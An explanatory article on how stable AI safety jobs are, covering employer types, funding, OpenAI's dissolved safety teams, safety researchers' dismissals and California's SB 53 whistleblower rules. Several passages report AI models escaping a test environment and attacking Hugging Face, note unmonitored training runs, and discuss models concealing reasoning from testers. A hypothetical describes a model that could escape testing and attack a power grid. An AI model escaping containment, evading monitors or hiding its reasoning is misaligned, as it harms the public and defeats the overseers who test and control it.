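# Job security in AI safety: how stable employers are and what that means for a career

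## Who employs AI safety workers, and in what ways can their jobs fail?

AI safety is research, engineering and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems act against their developers' intentions. Much of the work is technical. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. They also look for training methods that make models behave reliably, and study what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer, which is called interpretability. Others write the rules a company follows before it releases a model, advise legislators, protect a model's files from theft, or handle payroll and recruitment for the organisations that do this work.

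Most AI safety workers work for one of four kinds of employer. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. Nonprofits use donations to fund research, advocacy and training. Universities employ professors interested in AI safety, along with the students and junior researchers who work with them. Governments run AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and study their risks. The UK and the US opened theirs in 2023 and have since renamed both. A smaller group works at start-ups that sell safety or security tools.

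### The size of the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), the most detailed recent count, estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers make one). Roughly 600 did technical work and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's estimate for 2022 was 400. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* (2023) also put the field at about 400, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000.

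These numbers are rough because McAleese guessed each headcount from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. He wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had found organisations with the help of an AI search tool and then visited their websites.

His figures for the labs look especially low. He credited Anthropic with 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind with 30 and OpenAI with 15, but a commenter replied that Google DeepMind's team had passed 40. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) published a later count in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short digest of the column, she found about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. According to the digest, nobody has defined a "safety" role here. Olson's total may therefore combine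 different jobs, such as studying deception in models and removing abusive content from a chatbot.

McAleese listed every organisation but did not group them by type of employer. The table groups them, and its last column shows how the shares change if Olson's lab figure replaces McAleese's.

| Employer | Staff, from McAleese's lists | Share | Share with Olson's lab figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | about 570 | 52% | 42% |
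| Universities | about 190 | 17% | 14% |
| Governments | about 150 | 14% | 11% |
| Frontier labs | about 110 | 10% | 28% |
| Other companies | about 75 | 7% | 5% |

Nonprofits come out as the largest employer either way. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, also reports that nonprofit posts had been the most common AI jobs on the charity's job board, except for a short period in early 2024 when companies and governments each overtook them. The charity added that it may be better at finding nonprofit vacancies because it is a nonprofit that works closely with others.

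The true total is probably well above 1,100. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* suggests that McAleese's figure might be an undercount, because it covers only organisations that call their work AI safety. The article puts the number of people focused on the most important AI risks at "a few thousand". A university researcher commented on McAleese's post that many academics also do safety research without using the label. Some of McAleese's figures are too high, though. McAleese counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a staff member there thought that only perhaps a quarter of its work belonged in the count. If the missing people are mostly academics, the university share in the table is too low.

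McAleese's lists also show how young and small the employers are. Of the 66 active organisations in his technical table, 52 were founded in 2021 or later, and 38 have five or fewer safety staff. There is very little history for judging how long such organisations last, and losing one founder or donor may be enough to end a group of five.

### Who pays, and on what terms

**Frontier labs** pay salaries from customer revenue and investors' money. Anthropic, one of these labs, had more than 5,000 employees when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Employment in the United States is usually at-will, meaning either side may end it at any time for any lawful reason. Federal law requires large companies to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but no notice is required to dismiss one person. UK employees, including those at Google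 DeepMind's London headquarters, have somewhat more protection. They have a right to notice, and after two years' service they can challenge an unfair dismissal. That wait falls to six months in January 2027.

Lab employees usually receive part of their pay in shares that become theirs in instalments over several years. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) describes the effect as "golden handcuffs", meaning that people stay longer than they think they should because leaving is expensive. People who are dismissed also normally lose the shares they have not yet received, but lab pay is high enough that those who save can afford a long job search. A lab's commercial success does little to protect the jobs of its safety staff. They are a few per cent of the workforce, and the company's leaders can spend their funding on something else even in a year of record revenue.

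**Nonprofits** get most of their funding from foundations and wealthy individuals, through grants that often last one to three years. Time-limited grant funding that pays salaries is called soft money. US nonprofits, like labs, generally employ people at will, and the director or board formally decides to let someone go. In practice, a donor who may never have met the employee often makes that decision by not renewing a grant. A nonprofit job advertised as "permanent" therefore has a contract with no end date, but the grants that fund it usually have one.

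One way to judge an employer's stability is by its runway, which is how long an organisation or person can last on reserves at the present rate of spending. A nonprofit with $1.2 million in the bank that spends $100,000 a month has a runway of twelve months.

Funder concentration is the dependence of an organisation or field on very few donors. It is high in AI safety, where one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), probably provides more than half of the philanthropic money.

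An organisation's runway can also shrink suddenly because of a clawback, a legal demand to return money already paid, often made by a bankrupt donor's estate. Many nonprofits had not considered this risk until the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. An organisation that has already spent the grant on salaries may have to repay it from other funds.

**Universities** offer both the most secure jobs in the field and some of the least secure. A US university pays tenured professors from its own funds and can dismiss them only on narrow grounds, such as serious misconduct, a financial emergency or the closure of a whole programme. Tenure-track professors usually face a single review after about six years that decides whether they get tenure. UK universities have no tenure in the American sense and can make even permanent lecturers redundant.

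Safety researchers who join a well-known professor's group benefit from the professor's reputation, but the professor's tenure does not protect their jobs. Postdoctoral researchers and research engineers typically hold fixed-term contracts of one to three years, and doctoral students have funding for a set period. Much of this money comes from outside grants that the professor has won. If a grant ends and no new one replaces it, staff can lose their jobs without being dismissed, because their contracts expire.

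**Governments** pay their institutes' staff from public budgets, which legislatures normally approve a year at a time. New civil servants are on probation, commonly for six months in the UK and one or two years in the US federal service, when managers can dismiss them with few formalities. After that, a manager must give reasons and follow a procedure to dismiss them, and they can appeal. Institutes also recruit technical specialists on fixed terms or borrow them from other employers, and these specialists lack the full protection of a career civil servant.

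Civil service rules protect a person's employment, but a minister or agency head can still give a government AI safety institute a different task, and a legislature can remove its budget. Government is therefore the clearest case where someone may keep their job but lose the work they took it to do.

### Losing the job, the team or the purpose

People who call an AI safety job "unstable" may mean any of three things. Job loss is when a person's employment ends through layoff, dismissal, expired funding or closure. Team dissolution is when a named team ends, and its members may move to other work in the organisation, leave, or lose their jobs. The best-known example is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company disbanded in 2024. Mission drift is when the purpose of a job or organisation changes while the job itself continues.

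AI safety jobs can fail in quite separate ways. Ruth, a hypothetical researcher, works at a frontier lab on a team of eight that looks for signs that a model is concealing its reasoning from its testers.

Suppose the lab cuts every department by a tenth and Ruth's manager chooses to lay her off. Ruth has lost her job, but the lab still has a team on concealed reasoning, because the other seven members carry on with the same experiments under the same team name.

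Now suppose that the lab keeps everyone but breaks up the team and spreads its members over four departments. Ruth joins the group that trains the next model. She keeps her salary and her research question, which she may even find easier to study there. But she loses seven colleagues with whom she shared code and ideas, and a manager whose whole job was to argue for that work.

In the last version, the team keeps its name, manager and eight members, but its assignments change over a year. Senior staff ask less often about concealment and more often why the model refuses harmless requests from paying customers. By December, Ruth is doing useful product work on full pay, but it is a job she would never have applied for.

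Which of these is worst for Ruth depends on why she took the job. For someone with a family to support, a work visa tied to the employer and little in savings, the worst outcome is losing the job. For someone who chose the lab over a better-paid job because of the research, drift may do more harm than a layoff. A researcher who is laid off can take her question to another employer, but with drift, Ruth may take two years to realize that she is no longer working on hers. Drift also has no clear date, whereas a layoff comes with a letter and a dissolution generally comes with an announcement or at least a leak.

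One of these events can also lead to another, which can make the statistics misleading. If Ruth resigns in December because the work has changed, she has not suffered job loss under the definition above, and no count of layoffs will include her, even though she is out of work because of something her employer did. A lab could lose most of its original safety researchers this way while dismissing almost nobody, so a low layoff rate is weak evidence that safety jobs there are stable.

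To judge how likely such incidents are, a job-seeker needs a hazard rate rather than a list of incidents. A hazard rate is the rate at which an event occurs among those still exposed to it. Suppose that observers follow a set of teams for a combined 60 team-years and see six of them dissolve. The hazard rate is 6/60, or 10% per team per year. If it stays constant, the chance that a given team still exists after four years is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Closures are easy to find because journalists write about them, but total team-years are much harder to count because teams that quietly continue make no news. Anyone who leaves those teams out will overstate the danger.

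The hazard rates of different employers are also correlated, because a common shock, such as a market fall or a change of government, can threaten several employers at once. As an indication of scale, Nolan put Anthropic's market value at about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. A fall like that reduces the savings of lab researchers who hold the shares, and it reduces what shareholders can give to nonprofits. A researcher who left the lab for a nonprofit in search of security might therefore still have a salary that depends on the lab's share price.

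## How often do AI companies dissolve or reorganise their safety teams?

Most known cases of a frontier lab dissolving a safety team are at OpenAI, which has ended one roughly once a year since 2023. It dissolved three named teams between May 2024 and February 2026. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded a fourth, which the company denies. No layoffs are known in any of the four cases, and staff moved to other teams or resigned.

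In 2023, Microsoft laid off a team working on responsible AI, and Meta broke one up. There seems to be no well-documented case of Anthropic or Google DeepMind dissolving a team that works on catastrophic risks, although a company can reorganise its staff without outsiders noticing.

### OpenAI's teams, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023, and by December the company had given up looking for a successor. According to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), OpenAI replaced his division with three groups. Safety Systems would work on releasing models safely, Preparedness would assess new models for dangers, and Superalignment would look for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Only Safety Systems has clearly survived.

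OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. OpenAI announced it in July 2023 and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month, saying it would spread the work across its research groups. Leike said on X that safety had become a lower priority than products, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken 'a backseat to shiny products'*. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, cites a Fortune report that Superalignment did not get the computing power OpenAI had promised.

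OpenAI's **AGI Readiness** team ended in October 2024. It advised on how well prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years at OpenAI, citing limits on what he could publish as one reason. Obsolete reports that other departments absorbed his team.

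OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted about 16 months. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams. According to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026), OpenAI confirmed the transfers and called the change a routine reorganisation. Achiam took the new title of "chief futurist" and told colleagues five months later that he was leaving.

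Mission Alignment's place on this list is debatable. The Next Web calls it Superalignment's successor, but Platformer describes its purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, which is very different from technical research on controlling AI. A count limited to research teams would leave it out.

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, and gave her the title of vice president of research and safety, according to Maxwell Zeff in Wired. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, told staff that week that he was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. The teams kept their work and their members, so this was a reorganisation rather than a dissolution, but it put the people who check models under an executive who also helps to build them.

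### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team judged whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, such as a major cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon, and designed safeguards. The team was unsettled long before 2026. OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 for what he called an internship on one of the company's healthcare teams. A spokesperson then told Obsolete that OpenAI had distributed preparedness work across several teams. The company appears to have had no head of Preparedness for most of the next year, until it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026.

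The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the story, then added a denial from OpenAI on 18 August: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

OpenAI told The Next Web that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times had similarly described senior staff in existing teams taking over separate subjects. Nobody appears to have lost their job. Scandinaro stayed and now works on self-improving AI.

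Whether those leaders and their staff still form a team called Preparedness remains in dispute. OpenAI's denial named Jain but no head of Preparedness, and the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. The Preparedness Framework, the company's written procedure for handling dangerous capabilities, remains in force under that name, but it could do so even if the team that wrote it no longer existed.

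The 2025 statement also makes the date uncertain. If OpenAI had already spread the work across several teams fifteen months earlier, the change in July 2026 may have been smaller than reported. It also means OpenAI restored a head of Preparedness once before and could do so again. The case looks more like a dissolution than a surviving team, but it is too uncertain to count with the other three.

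| Team | Lifespan | Size | OpenAI's stated reason | What became of the members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Not reported | To spread the work across research groups | Leaders resigned; some members moved to similar work and others resigned |
| AGI Readiness | Ended October 2024; start not reported | Not reported | Not reported; its leader had resigned | Other departments absorbed them |
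| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | 7 | Routine reorganisation | All moved to other teams; the leader resigned in July 2026 |
| Preparedness (disputed) | Late 2023 to July 2026, on the Financial Times' account | Not reported | Closer integration of safety and model development | Moved to other teams; no known job losses |

### Resignations after a team ends

The absence of layoffs makes these jobs look more secure than they were. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety across the company and that only about 16 were left by August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He thought those who left were "individually giving up" and had not coordinated their exits.

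That is a loss of nearly half in under a year. The figures come from a single critic of the company, Kokotajlo, who left before many of the others, and they cover more people than the Superalignment team. But Goldman names eight people who left, including OpenAI's co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo also said that some researchers who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects, so some of the work continued after Superalignment ended.

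More people left OpenAI in 2026, most of them leaders. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. In October David Robinson resigned after three and a half years. He had led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). That autumn OpenAI also reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which is different from a reorganisation.

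Many people outside safety were leaving OpenAI too. Its chief revenue officer, former chief operating officer and head of applications all left their posts within about a month, while the company was preparing to go public. Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left by August, according to The Next Web. Some of the turnover in safety is therefore part of the general turnover at OpenAI rather than a result of the company's attitude to safety.

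For more junior staff, a change of leader can matter almost as much as the end of a team. A researcher who joined Preparedness at the start and stayed until July 2026 would have worked under three heads, with a gap of about ten months between the second and third. Each new head could have changed the priorities, and the researcher would have had to justify any long project again.

### xAI, Meta and Microsoft

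**xAI**, Elon Musk's AI company, may have had little safety work to dissolve. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, announced his departure in February 2026. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that half of the company's twelve founders had left by then, and that the exact reasons were unclear. The day after Ba's announcement, Musk told staff that he was organising the company into four areas. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) lists them as the Grok chatbot, coding, video, and a project to build a software company run by AI agents, none of which has safety in its name.

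Musk said the changes were meant to help the company move faster, and wrote that it "had to part with some people". Two former employees gave The Verge a different account, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. One said that many staff had become disillusioned with the company's lack of safety standards and its focus on sexual content. The other said the company did no safety work at all.

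These accounts are compatible, because Musk was explaining why he had reorganised the company and let people go, while the former employees were describing what it was like to work there. Both former employees were anonymous, and "zero safety whatsoever" is probably an exaggeration, given that Ba's job included safety. Still, the organisation chart had no safety division, which supports the general complaint. The episode is little evidence of how often safety teams close, because no reporter identified a safety team that xAI had closed.

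Meta's cut of about 600 AI jobs in October 2025 is hard to classify for another reason. Nusca (2025) reported in *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more* that the cut fell on the FAIR research laboratory and the AI product and infrastructure teams. Meta spared the group building its largest language models and was still hiring for it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

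It is not known whether the 600 included safety staff. No unit on the list has safety in its name, but Meta's history suggests that some people doing such work could have been affected. In November 2023 the company split up its Responsible AI team, which had looked for problems such as unfair treatment of some groups of users. Most members moved to the generative AI product group, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Two years later Meta cut jobs in product and infrastructure teams. Any former Responsible AI members still there could have lost their jobs, and news reports would have described them only as AI workers.

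**Microsoft** is the clearest case of a company laying off a whole team. Its ethics and society team, which helped product designers anticipate harm from AI features, had about 30 members in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 reduced it to seven. Microsoft laid off those seven in early 2023, while cutting 10,000 jobs across the company. It kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules.

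A reorganisation can come before job loss, as it did for Microsoft's team. Most of the team moved to other jobs inside the company in 2022, in transfers that looked much like those at OpenAI, and the few who stayed behind were then easy to cut. But the Microsoft and Meta teams of 2023 worked mainly on fairness and harm from existing products, so they are only a rough guide to what happens to researchers who study catastrophic risks.

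### Continuity at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has had an interpretability team since it was founded in 2021. DeepMind, which became Google DeepMind in 2023, had a technical safety team by 2017. In early 2024, Google DeepMind brought its safety researchers together in a single safety and alignment organisation.

Both companies seem to have added staff, but the data are poor. Olson's 2026 total for the labs is far higher than McAleese's figures from the year before, but she probably counted a wider range of jobs, so comparing them doesn't give a growth rate.

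Anthropic has also hired people who left OpenAI. Leike moved there in May 2024 to lead a team with a similar purpose to Superalignment, and Schulman followed in August. When a team ended, researchers like them changed employers but largely kept working on the same subject. Schulman stayed only about six months before leaving for a start-up. Scandinaro moved the other way, giving up a job at Anthropic to run Preparedness at OpenAI.

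These two labs may not be as much safer as employers as they appear, partly because OpenAI's closures were easy to report. OpenAI gave its teams memorable names and announced their launches publicly, whereas a lab that moves five people between groups unknown to outsiders does not make the news. Google also split up a broadly similar team in early 2024, which had reviewed new products against the company's AI principles. The difference between OpenAI and its two rivals is probably real, because former employees and journalists watch all three closely, but its size is much less certain.

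### Does safety work better inside research teams?

OpenAI has usually defended these changes by arguing that safety staff are more useful when they work closely with the people who build models. In the July 2026 memo that Zeff obtained, chief research officer Mark Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar argument when the Financial Times reported the end of Preparedness, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

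A separate testing team often sees a model only when training is nearly over. In April 2025 Obsolete cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers with only a few days may find a serious problem but have little time to get it fixed. A safety researcher in the training group might have noticed the same problem weeks earlier, when the training was still easy to change.

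The usual objection to moving safety staff into product teams is that they lose independence. Suppose a tester finds, three days before a model's release, that it can plan a cyberattack. If her manager is also responsible for the release, he has to weigh her finding against his own deadline and may decide it can wait for the next version. The head of a separate safety team has no such deadline and can take the finding straight to the chief executive.

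Splitting safety work by subject also means that no single team has a full view of it, a problem The Next Web raises about Preparedness. A former employee told Obsolete that safety information at OpenAI was already so divided in 2025 that it was hard to tell what the company had promised and who was working on it.

How much weight each argument deserves depends on the team's purpose. Superalignment was meant to invent methods for controlling AI, and such methods are useless unless the people training models adopt them, so integration makes sense for that kind of work. Preparedness was meant to check whether other people's models were too dangerous, and a team is in a weak position to do that if it reports to those people. Chen's argument is therefore a better defence of what happened to Superalignment than of what happened to Preparedness.

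A company can also place the independent check above its research teams. OpenAI has a staff Safety Advisory Group and a Safety and Security Committee on its board. When these bodies work, they can overrule a research manager even if every safety researcher sits in a research team. Outsiders have had trouble judging whether these bodies work. For example, the framework OpenAI published in April 2025 described the staff group's role but did not name its members.

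A separate team doesn't guarantee influence either. Superalignment had two prominent leaders and a public promise of computing power, but apparently could not get it. One former senior employee told Obsolete that by mid-2024 Mądry had been the only person in a safety role with any real power. If that is right, the influence was his personally, and OpenAI removed it when it reassigned him.

Events in the summer of 2026 provided evidence for both sides. OpenAI models under test escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. This happened before the July changes, so having a Preparedness team did not prevent it. Some of the weaknesses were in the research systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had not monitored every training and test run in which models used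 tools. Safety staff working alongside the researchers might have been better placed to notice that gap.

After the reorganisation, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. A serious alert from its new monitoring system now goes to the safety, security and research teams together. This is good evidence that a company with an integrated structure can stop work on a model, but weaker evidence that the structure led to the pauses, because OpenAI had just had a very public failure and has not said who made the decision.

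Robinson's criticism suggests that how a company organises its safety staff may matter less than either side assumes, because he objected to a way of working that a company could adopt under any structure. In the essay he published when he resigned, described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he criticised OpenAI's habit of releasing products, looking for problems and then fixing them. He argued that this approach guarantees occasional failures, which grow as models become more capable.

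### The deadline of 31 December 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on AI safety, now puts some pressure on companies to have named safety teams. Six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which has been part of SpaceX since February.

The accord had no deadlines until December. After meeting the companies on 3 December, the White House said that each would set up its own team to check the safety of its models, and bring in an outside auditor, before the end of the month. The companies must also have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day. These details come from a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets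 deadline for external auditor*.

These commitments may create jobs but offer little security to the people who take them. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published deadlines do not set a minimum size for the internal team or specify whom it should report to. A lab that already has safety staff could comply by relabelling some of them as the internal team, and could reorganise them again in February.

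If the former employees' description of xAI is even roughly accurate, the deadline could change more at SpaceX than at OpenAI, because SpaceX would have to build a team it does not have. OpenAI has told reporters that its Preparedness team still exists, so it could present Jain's existing staff as the internal team it has now promised the White House to monitor model safety, without hiring anyone.

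## Can safety researchers be dismissed for how they do their work?

Yes, and in the United States the employer rarely has to show that the researcher did anything wrong. OpenAI's reorganisations led to no known layoffs, but since April 2024 the company has reportedly fired six people who worked or had worked on safety. Five were reportedly fired over their handling of confidential information. Other dismissals may have gone unreported.

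### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni studied chain-of-thought monitorability, which is whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Korbak and Balesni had also helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

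The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said that day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work requires (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October, OpenAI added that an investigation had found breaches of "clear policies", but it did not describe any specific breach. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

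The researchers gave their side on 8 October in a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni give the fullest version of the researchers' answers in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him verbally, but never in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said nobody told him which messages were the problem. According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented, OpenAI was still working out its internal policies, and Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood at the time.

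Balesni said OpenAI told him on his exit call that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, he was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

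Wang's case was about an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. The executive's messages appeared mixed in with her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes.

The three also denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. The Information had reported on 1 September that the model's design might make its reasoning harder to monitor. The three argued that the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs. They mentioned another rumour, about a memo shared at board level, and said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

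OpenAI's replies leave it unclear how much the dismissals had to do with the researchers' work with METR. Forlini writes that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not link the firings to METR or to Hugging Face. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR each of the three had broken policies more than once and, in NPR's paraphrase, that the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluator. That wording suggests that the work with the evaluator was at least part of the complaint. METR declined to comment.

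Both sides could be partly right about the rules, because OpenAI may have had a clear general policy on confidential information but never written down how it applied to this kind of audit. Outsiders cannot check, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they have not seen it. The company may have good reasons not to publish it, such as privacy or the sensitivity of the information.

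No public ruling or independent inquiry seems to have resolved the dispute since. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, but the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the Hugging Face attack, not whistleblowing, and relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws.

### When sharing information is part of the job

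Most technology company employees can avoid this kind of trouble by never showing internal documents to outsiders, but a safety researcher's job often requires it. When the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal records of the Hugging Face attack, somebody at OpenAI had to answer their questions. Such contact is likely to increase, since Sam Altman promised in September to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and outside auditors are due under the White House accord.

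Safety researchers risk dismissal when daily practice is looser than the written rules. A typical confidentiality agreement forbids employees to share internal information without authorisation, but during a fast-moving audit the authorisation may be a manager's "fine, send it" in a chat. Weeks later, a security team looking for the source of a leak finds the document in an outsider's inbox and checks the disclosure against the written policy. By then the manager may have left, or may remember approving a shorter version. The researcher could lose their job for sharing too much, even though sharing too little would have obstructed the audit.

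Labs have reasons to be strict about disclosure. Competitors would like to know how an unreleased model works, and a detailed account of a cyberattack could help someone repeat it. If a lab excused every disclosure made in the name of safety, it would lose most of its secrets, including those that protect the public. Whether staff can tell in advance what the lab allows is a harder question.

The dismissals could make other staff more cautious even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because colleagues don't know which acts cost three people who worked with outsiders their jobs. The safest response for them is to talk less to all outside groups, including the auditors. OpenAI told staff in a memo that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included setting out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

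### Earlier dismissals

In a similar dispute in 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time working on safety, for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Researchers* adds that the firings followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two had supposedly leaked.

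Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June that the alleged leak was a planning document on safety and security. He said he had sent it to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive, and that sharing such drafts was normal at the time. He also said OpenAI had earlier warned him for sending the board a memo criticising its security. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal. Balesni's defence two years later was much the same, so the limits on sharing were in dispute at OpenAI well before the Hugging Face investigation.

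The sixth dismissal, of a senior safety executive in January 2026, did not involve confidential information. She had opposed the planned release of erotic content on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to US radio station KFGO's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that she had also raised child-safety concerns and was dismissed within weeks of her objections. OpenAI denies that the two were connected. The timing is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't show which account is true.

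In the best-known case outside OpenAI, Google and Timnit Gebru disagree about whether she was dismissed. Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020, when managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for agreeing and said that if Google did not meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned and Google fired her. Google said the paper had ignored relevant research and that she had submitted it too late for a proper review.

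### What US law protects

If one of the October three sued, the main question would be whether OpenAI had dismissed them for an illegal reason, such as retaliation for a legally protected report. At-will employment allows dismissal for any lawful reason, so a court might never have to decide whether OpenAI's policies were clear or whether anyone broke them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier AI developers from retaliating against "covered employees" for reporting certain dangers or violations to certain recipients, and from enforcing policies or contracts that prevent such reports. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but says it is unclear exactly who qualifies. It also says the protection applies only to people whose employment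 contracts are governed by California law.

SB 53's ban on silencing contracts responds to an older problem. Sayidali and colleagues write that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The law would stop a lab from using such a contract to block a report to the state attorney general, but it has no comparable protection for talking to a newspaper.

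Suppose a researcher named Omar tests models at a lab in San Francisco. He finds that an unreleased model can escape its test environment and could probably shut down a regional power grid. His managers continue the project. Omar sends his results to the attorney general, and three weeks later the lab fires him for mishandling confidential data. His claim under SB 53 would go through five steps.

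1. His employer must be a "frontier developer", meaning a company that trains models using more than a set amount of computing power. Omar's lab is one. A nonprofit that only tests other companies' models is not, so its staff could not use this law against it.
2. Omar must be a covered employee. He probably is, because he assesses whether models could cause a disaster. A colleague in payroll probably is not, although California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported a suspected breach of the law.
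3. He must have reported to a recipient on the law's list. The text published by FindLaw names the attorney general, federal authorities, anyone with authority over the employee, and other covered employees with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Omar chose the first.
4. He needs reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken SB 53's safety rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025), that means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An attack on a power grid could plausibly reach either figure. Omar can be mistaken about the danger as long as his belief was reasonable.
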